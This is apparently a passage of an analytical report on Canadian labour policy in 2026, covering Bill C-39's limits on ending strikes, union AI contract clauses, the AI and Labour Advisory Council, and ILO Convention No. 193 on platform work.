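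After receiving 208 written submissions, the government narrowed the review. It launched a second round of consultations in July, saying it had learned that changes should be "carefully targeted". AI was not among the round's seven specific topics, though participants could still raise other issues. The document for the round summarizes what employers and unions had said about section 107, slow grievances and bad-faith bargaining, but not what they had said about AI. The round closed on 2 August, according to the Government of Canada's *Targeted Consultations on Building Canada Strong for All* (2026).

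On 9 September the Government of Canada (2026) released its "What We Heard" report on labour relations. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Unions, employers split on government intervention in labour disputes* (2026), the main disagreement in the report was over how much power Ottawa should have to intervene in labour disputes. Bea Bruske said the report reflected what unions had been telling the government, but she warned in the Canadian Labour Congress' *CLC warns Labour Code report leaves door open to restrictions* (2026) that it could still lead to limits on strikes. AI doesn't seem to have featured much in the argument that followed.

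Twelve days later the government introduced Bill C-39, which revises the Code's collective bargaining rules but probably leaves sections 51 to 55 as they are. The main bargaining changes listed in *'A good step in the right direction'* (Dobson, 2026) are special mediators, an obligation to start bargaining early and a codified section 107. None of these concerns technological change. The bill runs to 232 pages, according to *On Bill C-39* by the labour law professor David Doorey (Perspectives Journal, 2026), so it could contain a smaller amendment that does.

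The bill could still weaken the technological change provisions without amending them. A union's leverage under these provisions comes largely from the right to strike during a contract, and the minister's power to end strikes under section 107 could apply to such a strike too.

### The AI and Labour Advisory Council

AI minister Evan Solomon was setting up a council while another part of the government reviewed the Code. He met more than a dozen unions in spring 2026, including the CLC, Unifor, the Teamsters and CUPE, and wanted to stay in regular contact with them. BetaKit's *Canada to create AI and Labour Advisory Council, Solomon says* reports that the unions raised skills training, algorithmic transparency and human involvement in decisions.

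Solomon's office described the council as a "standing consultation mechanism between labour and the AI ministry". It would advise on AI's effects on the labour market and inform rules that affect workers. Solomon told BetaKit that the earlier meetings were meant to show union leaders that the government was writing its strategy "with labour in mind", which is different from asking them what the strategy should be.

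The council first met in September 2026. According to CUPE, its members are representatives of 12 unions, Solomon, Secretary of State for Labour John Zerucelli, and Senator Hassan Yussuff. Yussuff was president of the CLC before Bruske. At the meeting, CUPE raised its proposed amendments to Bill C-36 and asked for notice, consultation and negotiation when employers introduce AI.

The council can only advise and has no power over legislation. Even if ministers took all its advice, it would have no role when a company buys a particular system. It also deals mainly with the AI ministry, while the labour side of government is responsible for the Canada Labour Code. Zerucelli's membership helps, but CUPE's list of members doesn't include Patty Hajdu, the senior minister who announced the results of the Code review.

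Unions have already advised this government. CUPE had a representative on the task force for the AI strategy but still complained that the consultation was rushed and favoured corporate interests. In February 2025, *Unions Power Prosperity*, the report of the Union-Led Advisory Table that Bruske chaired, warned that AI was among the pressures on mid- and late-career workers in vulnerable jobs. Sixteen months later, the government promised in its AI strategy to assess the training available to mid-career workers.

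A House of Commons committee had instead recommended including labour among the perspectives on the government's existing AI advisory council. Union members there would have heard industry's advice to ministers and could have challenged it immediately. A separate council gives unions more time with ministers but no chance to answer other advisers directly, so ideally they would sit on both.

Australia has also chosen to give unions a forum without a veto. Its employment minister, Amanda Rishworth, said that tripartism, in which government, employers and unions discuss policy together, "does not, and should not, involve a right of veto", according to HR Leader, an Australian trade publication. Withholding a veto is sensible for a body that advises on national policy, because elected governments should make the laws. How much say a union should have over software in its members' workplace is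 a separate question.

The Canadian council could be more useful if it published its advice and ministers had to respond in writing. Bill C-36 may be its first test. If the government accepts none of CUPE's amendments and doesn't explain why, unions will have reason to doubt that the meetings are worth attending.

### AI clauses in union contracts

Unions don't have to wait for Parliament, because they can negotiate rules on AI themselves. So far they have won a few modest ones.

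One of the first in Canada covers staff at the University of Toronto. In autumn 2026 more than 6,100 of them, including academic advisers, lab assistants and a piano technician, were about to strike on the day students returned. The university had said it would save $20 million partly by not replacing staff who left, much like the telecom company in the example. Wexler (2026), in *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI*, reports that the two sides settled at the last minute. The new contract has stronger job protections and a letter of intent on AI, which recognizes a need to:

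- protect employees' data;
- use human judgement to review employment decisions;
- make AI training available;
- monitor AI's effects on administrative work.

The letter doesn't stop the university from replacing anyone with a chatbot. Feyisama Adara of the United Steelworkers local called it a "huge win" and "the first point on the board", and the second description seems more accurate. The monitoring may be the most useful part of the letter, because it should give the union evidence for the next round of talks. For now, the job protections elsewhere in the contract probably do more for someone worried about AI, because they don't depend on proving why a job disappeared.

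CUPE similarly argues in its bargaining guide that no single AI clause can protect workers, so locals should go through the whole contract and add protections over several rounds of bargaining, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). CUPE recommends that workers have a right to a full explanation of any decision an AI system makes about them, and that employers be banned from using AI in discipline or dismissal. It also suggests using clauses against contracting out to stop employers from handing union members' work to AI. Many contracts already restrict giving work to outside companies. If a supplier's chatbot answers calls, a union can argue that the supplier is doing its members' work. But an arbitrator might see the chatbot as a tool the employer has rented, so it would be safer to mention AI in the clause.

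#### The Ontario hospital ruling

The Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU) asked for much less than the University of Toronto staff got. The union, which has more than 200,000 members and is raising AI at almost every bargaining table, wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. The case covered 14,000 allied health and paramedical employees at 57 hospitals. On 17 August 2026, a three-member arbitration board chaired by Colin Johnston turned down the request, Canadian HR Reporter reports. The board found no need to change the contract's existing article on technological change, because the wording was already broad enough to capture AI-related changes.

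Despite its partial defeat, OPSEU can quote the board's words if a hospital brings in AI and claims that the old article doesn't apply. The ruling doesn't bind the federal labour board, which applies a different text, but a federal union could cite it to argue that old language about technology can cover AI.

OPSEU's proposal was also very broad. Hospitals use AI in scanners, dictation software and email, and a notice for each would make the few important ones easy to miss. A duty to give notice when AI will assign, evaluate or replace staff would have been easier to defend.

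Most Ontario hospital workers can't legally strike, so arbitrators write their contracts when talks fail. Arbitrators generally try to reproduce what the two sides would have agreed to if a strike had been possible, and they look at what other unions have won. That makes them reluctant to introduce a new kind of clause. University staff who could threaten to shut down the start of term got a letter on AI, while hospital workers who relied on arbitrators didn't get a notice clause. These are only two cases, but they are consistent with that reluctance. They suggest that unions with the right to strike will have to win AI clauses first, and that arbitrators may then extend them to workers who can't strike.

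### What employers say against it

Wexler reports that employers have resisted AI clauses by arguing that the technology moves too fast and that nobody knows its effects yet. This is a fair objection to a detailed clause that will be out of date in a year, but not to notice and consultation, which are most useful when the effects are uncertain. The parties could also agree to reopen a clause every year.

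Delay is the more practical worry, because suppliers now update AI products every few months, and a company that had to give 120 days' notice of each update would always be running old software. A four-month wait takes up less than 7% of the life of a system the company keeps for five years, but a third of the life of one it replaces after a year. Basing the duty on what the software does to workers would solve this, because a new version doing the same job would need no new notice. A company can also give notice while it is still testing a system, and large companies often test for months anyway.

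Consultation may also save time later. If call-centre agents had helped test the software, they might have caught its problem with accents before anyone was disciplined. In the OECD's 2022 survey of manufacturing and finance workers, those whose employers consulted staff about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Employers who consult are probably better employers in other ways, so consultation may explain only part of the difference.

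Confidentiality is a reasonable concern when a notice would reveal an unannounced product or large layoffs, or when the supplier's contract forbids disclosure. But the Code already requires employers to explain their reasons for a technological change and name the first employees it will affect. Unions can sign confidentiality agreements, and German works councils are legally required to keep business secrets. A union needs to know what data the software collects, what managers will use it for and how well it performed in tests, but it rarely needs the source code. Torys advises employers to document how they use AI in employment decisions, who is accountable and when a human must review the result. An employer that follows this advice has already written down much of what the union would ask for.

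If the supplier won't tell the employer how its software scores people, the employer can't pass that information on. That is a good reason not to use the software to discipline anyone.

Employers can object on principle, citing management rights. In Canadian labour law, managers generally keep every power that a statute or the collective agreement doesn't take away, such as the choice of equipment. Employers can argue that they should make the choice because they answer for the results. A union also answers to its current members, whose interests can differ from those of customers, patients or people looking for a first job. If a hospital found software that spotted tumours earlier, it would be wrong to let a staffing dispute delay its use for a year.

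This is a serious argument against requiring the union's agreement for every system. The case for requiring agreement is stronger for software used mainly to monitor or evaluate employees, since patients lose little if it is delayed. The argument hardly applies to CUPE's retraining proposal, under which the hospital would still choose its own software.

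## The speech in Geneva and the right to strike

Lily Chang, the CLC's secretary-treasurer, spoke at the International Labour Conference in Geneva on 10 June 2026. The CLC's 4 June response to the AI strategy had asked for a greater role for unions but had not mentioned strikes. In Geneva, Chang tied workers' influence to the right to strike, which the CLC and the federal government fought over for the rest of the year.

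### How the conference works

The conference is the annual meeting of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Its 187 member states met from 1 to 12 June, according to Dawn's *Gains generated by AI must benefit workers, says UN* (2026). Only governments vote at most United Nations meetings, but here each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four vote separately. The government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organizations. In Canada, this rule gives the CLC a strong claim to speak for workers.

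Delegates adopt conventions, which are treaties that bind only the countries that ratify them, and non-binding recommendations. They also debate a report from the ILO's Director-General. A speech in that debate presents a complaint to other countries' governments and unions, but it doesn't change any law.

### What Chang said and what the CLC added

The United Nations' *114th Session of the International Labour Conference* (2026), a page for the recording of that afternoon's debate, has no transcript. The best written source for the speech is therefore the CLC's own press release. It attributes these points to Chang:

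- Workers must be partners in decisions about the future of work, and governments should give them a meaningful role in shaping their economic future, including AI.
- Workers see AI's potential, but many worry about their jobs, privacy and futures.
- Too many governments and employers treat new technology as a chance to cut staff, intensify work and increase surveillance.
- Innovation has to come with strong labour protections and worker participation.
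- Workers can't have a "meaningful voice" in the economy or on the job unless they are free to form unions, negotiate together and strike.

The CLC then adds its own demands for Canada, repeating its calls for independent oversight and for protection against surveillance and discrimination. It also wants changes to the Canada Labour Code that would give workers a say in decisions about AI and better protect anyone whose job, working conditions or rights AI might affect.

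The release doesn't show that Chang raised any of these domestic demands in Geneva, including independent oversight. She had little reason to, since delegates from other countries can't amend the Canada Labour Code. But her accusation against employers was much sharper than anything in the 4 June statement.

### The Director-General's report

AI was already the theme of the debate. The ILO's Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, had titled his report to the conference *A moment of choice: Harnessing artificial intelligence for decent work*. In his opening speech on 1 June, he argued that workers should share the gains from AI through better wages and stronger protections. He said that the outcome depends on policies, institutions and "social dialogue", the ILO's term for talks among governments, employers and unions.

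Some union delegates wanted more detail. José Olivera, a Uruguayan teachers' union representative, complained that the word "teacher" never appears in the report's 30-odd pages, according to Education International's *International Labour Conference* (2026). But he welcomed the report's position that technology should complement human abilities and not replace them.

Chang and Houngbo agreed on a lot, and Houngbo also called for upholding fundamental rights at work. But "social dialogue" can mean anything from a meeting to a signed contract. A government that set up an advisory council on AI could say it was following Houngbo's advice, but if it also kept ending strikes, it would find it harder to say it was following Chang's.

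### Convention No. 193 on platform work

On 12 June, two days after Chang's speech, delegates adopted Convention No. 193, the first binding global standard for people who find work through digital platforms such as Uber. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026). Delegates ran out of time to finish a recommendation that would have given governments more detailed guidance.

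The convention has several articles on automated systems. The table draws on an article-by-article critique by Bot Populi, a website on digital policy.

| Article | What a ratifying country must require | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Platforms tell workers and their representatives about systems that monitor work, evaluate it or generate decisions about it | How much detail platforms must give |
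| 14 | Platforms use these systems consistently with fundamental rights at work | Whether anyone audits them |
| 15 | Workers can get a written explanation of significant adverse decisions, and a review with "appropriate human involvement" of some, such as suspension | How thorough the review must be, and whether it covers decisions a person made with software's help |
| 16 | Platforms use personal data only for the legitimate purpose they collected it for, and let workers see, correct and erase it | Data about groups of workers |
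| 17 | Platforms do not suspend or remove workers unlawfully or for discriminatory reasons | Specific protection for workers who organize |

Suppose a delivery app suspends a courier in Winnipeg because her average rating fell below 4.6. If Canada had ratified the convention and Manitoba had put it into law, she could ask for a written reason and a review involving a person. If the app had just offered her fewer deliveries, she might have no right to a review. Bot Populi also doubts that self-employed workers would get the rights in Article 15, and platforms classify many couriers that way.

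Her union could find out that the app uses ratings to suspend people, but the platform wouldn't have to consult the union about the rating threshold for suspension. The convention protects collective bargaining in general without guaranteeing bargaining over algorithms. Chang had asked for workers to be partners in such decisions, but the convention mostly gives them information and a way to appeal.

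#### What ratification would mean for Canada

Accounts differ on how Canada voted. Di Trolio (2026), in *Canada backs gig worker rights globally while restricting the right to strike*, reports that the whole Canadian delegation voted in favour, while Bot Populi lists Canada's government among those that abstained. Di Trolio is more likely to be right, because other sources contradict Bot Populi's list of abstentions. The list also includes Australia and Japan, but Human Rights Watch counts Australia as a supporter, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers* counts Japan as one.

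Either way, the vote doesn't bind Canada to follow the convention. The ILO's constitution requires governments to put a new convention before the authorities that could act on it, normally within a year and at most within 18 months, but governments can then decline to ratify it. Canada can also ratify a convention decades later, as it did in 2017 with the ILO's 1949 convention on collective bargaining.

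If Canada did ratify, it would have to bring its laws into line and report regularly to the ILO. The ILO can investigate and criticize a country that falls short but can't fine it, so enforcement depends mainly on publicity and political pressure.

The provinces would have to pass most of the laws needed to implement the convention. In 1937, in a case about ILO conventions on wages and working hours, the Privy Council ruled that Ottawa can't use a treaty to legislate on provincial matters. A province could refuse to pass new rules for ride-hailing, so Ottawa normally seeks provincial support before ratifying a convention like this one.

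Ratification also wouldn't help a bank's call-centre agent, because the convention covers only digital labour platforms. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, a post on a labour law blog, argues that governments could still use the convention's rules on explanation and human review as a benchmark for other workplaces. That seems sensible, since it matters little to a worker fired by software whether it belonged to an app or a bank. Bill C-36, the federal privacy bill, would go further than the convention in one respect, by expressly covering software that only assists a human decision.

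### Does a say over AI require the right to strike?

Chang's remarks on AI and on strikes fit together as an argument, although the release doesn't set it out in steps:

1. Workers need a say over how employers use AI.
2. They will have a real say only if they have bargaining power.
3. They have bargaining power only if they can credibly threaten to strike.
4. So a government that restricts strikes also reduces workers' say over AI.

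The first premise seems right for decisions about workplace software, though less so for basic protections such as a ban on discrimination. The software's effects vary from one employer to the next, and workers may disagree with a regulator about which trade-offs are worth making. Some would accept closer monitoring for higher pay, and others wouldn't accept it however much it paid. People can sometimes be safe without having a say, as regulators protect airline passengers well without letting them vote on aircraft design, but aircraft safety is a fairly uniform problem.

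The second and third premises are too strong, because a statute can give workers power without strikes. The clearest counterexample is German works councils, which have a say over monitoring technology. German law forbids them to strike, but they don't need to, because an employer can't introduce the technology without their consent or a conciliation committee's decision.

A defender of Chang's argument could answer that German unions can strike, and that their strength helped win and keep these laws. That is plausible, but it would mean that the strike supports workers' rights politically, not that workers need it each time an employer buys software.

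Consultation is a much weaker substitute, and it works best when both sides want the same thing. A company has its own reasons to fix software that misunderstands its agents, but it has less reason to listen when the union objects to something that saves it money, such as a faster pace of work.

So Chang's argument works better as a claim about Canada today than as a general truth. Canadian workers have no veto like the one German works councils have, and the technological change provisions help unions largely by letting them strike mid-contract. Her argument also fits the different results for University of Toronto staff, who could strike and won a letter on AI, and Ontario hospital workers, who mostly can't strike and won nothing new.

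Even a strong right to strike wouldn't guarantee workers a say over AI. A union can make only so many demands before its members tire of losing pay, and they may care more about wages than AI. About seven in ten Canadian employees have no union to call a strike, so they need AI laws regardless of strike law. The CLC therefore has good reason to keep asking for both AI laws and a strong right to strike.

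### How ministers use section 107

Chang also warned in Geneva against efforts to weaken bargaining and the right to strike. In Canada, the main disagreement was over section 107 of the Canada Labour Code, which lets the labour minister refer questions to the Canada Industrial Relations Board or direct it to take measures the minister considers necessary to settle a dispute. Ministers have used it to have the Board order people back to work and send disputes to binding arbitration without a vote in Parliament.

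The government has ended stoppages this way at Canada Post, the two big railways, and the ports of British Columbia and Montreal. Some were lockouts, including the one at the railways in August 2024, when the labour minister, Steven MacKinnon, stepped in within a day. A year later, striking Air Canada flight attendants defied an order to go back to work.

Counts of how often ministers have used the power differ. Di Trolio counts one use in 2023, eight in 2024 and at least one in 2025. The NDP's Leah Gazan put the number at eight in two years when she moved second reading of a bill to repeal section 107 on 27 May 2026, according to openparliament.ca's *An Act to amend the Canada Labour Code*. They may be counting different periods, or one may be counting orders and the other disputes. By either count, the provision, which dates from 1984, had become a routine way to end big strikes.

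On 10 September, the CLC listed its priorities for the Code. The first was for Parliament to repeal section 107, and the list did not include AI.

### The International Court of Justice opinion

Unions had won an important case three weeks before Chang spoke. On 21 May the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised by ten votes to four that ILO Convention No. 87, from 1948, protects the right to strike. The convention guarantees freedom of association but does not mention strikes, so employers at the ILO had argued for years that it doesn't cover them. Fietta's *ICJ renders its Advisory Opinion on the Right to Strike* explains that the ILO's Governing Body sent the question to the court in November 2023 after failing to settle it. According to Third World Network, the ILO had asked a world court to interpret a convention only once before, in 1932.

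The CLC had made a submission about Canada and helped pay for the case. But the opinion probably won't change Canadian law much, because it is only advisory and the Supreme Court of Canada had already ruled in 2015 that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects the right to strike. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports that the court in The Hague also stressed that it was not defining the exact scope of the right.

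Hardly anyone in Ottawa denies that workers have a right to strike, but Canadians disagree about whether a minister may end a strike because it harms the economy. The ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association has long held that governments may ban strikes in services whose interruption would endanger people's life, safety or health, and it doesn't generally count ports or railways among them. That supports the CLC's position, but the committee's findings don't bind Canadian courts, and the International Court of Justice did not settle the question.

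### Bill C-39

The government introduced Bill C-39, the Building Canada Strong Act, on 21 September. Most of the debate about its labour provisions has been about section 107, which the bill would keep and rewrite. Canadian Lawyer's *Federal change in right to strike splits labour bar* (2026) describes the process in the bill as introduced:

1. The conciliation period before a strike or lockout grows from 60 to 90 days.
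2. If the minister wants the option of using section 107, the minister must appoint a special mediator by day 75.
3. The mediator has up to 21 days to settle the dispute. If that fails, the mediator reports on the open issues, each side's position and the chance of a deal. The report becomes public five days later.
4. The federal employment department assesses how a stoppage would affect the country.
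5. Once a strike or lockout has begun, the minister can have the Board end it on finding that it would have a "significant adverse national impact".

The Canadian Press' *Proposed labour law changes* (2026) reports that, in judging the national interest, the minister could consider effects on the economy, serious social disruption, and whether the order would affect freedom of association.

#### The government's and employers' reasons

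The government presents the bill as a response to American trade aggression. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-39 Introduction* (2026) lists the reliable movement of goods and faster approval of big projects among its aims. The jobs minister, Patty Hajdu, said the bill sets a "higher bar" for intervention and keeps section 107 as a last resort. She also argued that a public report would pressure both sides to settle and might have prevented some earlier interventions.

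Employers had wanted stronger intervention when a dispute threatens the economy. The best argument for it is that strikes hurt people who have no part in the dispute and no say in the bargaining. If a port closes, farmers can't ship grain and factories may send workers home.

Siobhan Vipond, a CLC vice-president, answered that Parliament can already end such strikes by passing back-to-work legislation, according to The Canadian Press' *Labour group says Bill C-39 changes fail to protect workers' right* (2026). Parliament can act quickly, as it did in April 2021, when it ended a strike at the Port of Montreal on its fifth day. Unlike a decision by a minister, legislation requires MPs to vote in public first. The union lawyer Paul Cavalluzzo told Canadian Lawyer that Parliament, not a minister, should make the decision when a constitutional right is at stake.

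#### Does the bill widen the minister's power?

On paper, the bill narrows the minister's power under section 107, which currently has no national-interest test, requires no mediator's report and can be used before a strike starts. Christopher Pigott, a lawyer who acts for employers, told Canadian Lawyer that employers see the bill as reducing the government's options for this reason. The bill requires ministers to wait for a stoppage, which is hard to reconcile with Bea Bruske's prediction that they would use the new power pre-emptively.

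But they might not have to wait long after a strike begins. If the minister appointed the mediator on day 75 and the mediator reported on day 96, the report would be public on day 101. A strike couldn't start until about day 111 if the 21-day cooling-off period is unchanged. The minister could have nearly everything ready by then and end the strike on its first day. Bruske's other warning, that the right to strike could survive only on paper, is therefore more convincing, especially for ports and railways. Tom Doran, who leads the dockworkers' union in British Columbia, argued that every port dispute affects the economy.

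The bill could also make the minister's power easier to defend in court. Unions have challenged several section 107 orders, partly because the section is so vague about what the minister can do. If Parliament defines the power and attaches conditions to it, judges may be more willing to accept it. This may explain why a senior official said the bill gave the minister no new powers while unions saw it as a serious threat.

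#### How the power affects bargaining over technology

The power to end strikes can change a negotiation even if the minister never uses it. Suppose a port operator wants to install automated cranes, and the union demands a no-layoff promise that would cost the operator $50 million. A strike would cost the operator $5 million a day. If the operator expects a 20-day strike, it would expect to lose $100 million and would do better to make the promise. If it expects the minister to end the strike after four days, it would expect to lose only $20 million and would do better to refuse.

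The operator would still have to worry about arbitration in an ordinary pay dispute, because arbitrators regularly award raises. But they tend to avoid adding new kinds of clauses to a contract, so arbitration would probably weaken a union's position on automation and AI more than its position on pay. Automation has also been a bargaining issue at ports and railways for decades.

#### The CLC's campaign and the vote

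The CLC organized rallies at MPs' offices in October and set up its "war room" at the end of the month. In November, a House of Commons committee amended the bill to let the special mediator set the schedule for talks and to require a study and a House debate each time a minister ends a strike. Vipond dismissed the second change, saying "Afterthought has its place, but not instead of actually having rights." A vote before the order, instead of a debate after it, would have answered much of Vipond's objection.

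The CLC made little use of the link between AI and strikes that Chang had drawn in Geneva. Chang again called for "a meaningful voice at work" on 7 October in the Canadian Labour Congress' *World Day for Decent Work* (2026), but the release does not mention AI. Neither does the Canadian Labour Congress' *House passes Bill C-39 over public outcry* (2026), which argues that the bill violates ILO conventions and Canada's trade agreement with the European Union. The omission is understandable, since losing leverage over pay is a more immediate problem for strikers than AI. But it meant that MPs heard little about how the bill could affect bargaining over AI.

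The House passed the bill on 3 December. *Liberal MPs pass contentious Bill C-39, legislation set to go to Senate* (Ha, 2026) reports that every opposition party voted against it and that it passed on the government's slim majority. Unifor and the CLC both appealed to the Senate, which had the bill by that weekend. *‘Significant reservations’* (Serapio, 2026) reports that some First Nations leaders also oppose it, including Terry Teegee in British Columbia, who called it a setback to reconciliation. Senators can amend or delay the bill, but they rarely defeat one that the elected House has passed. If the strike provisions survive, unions will probably challenge them under the Charter.
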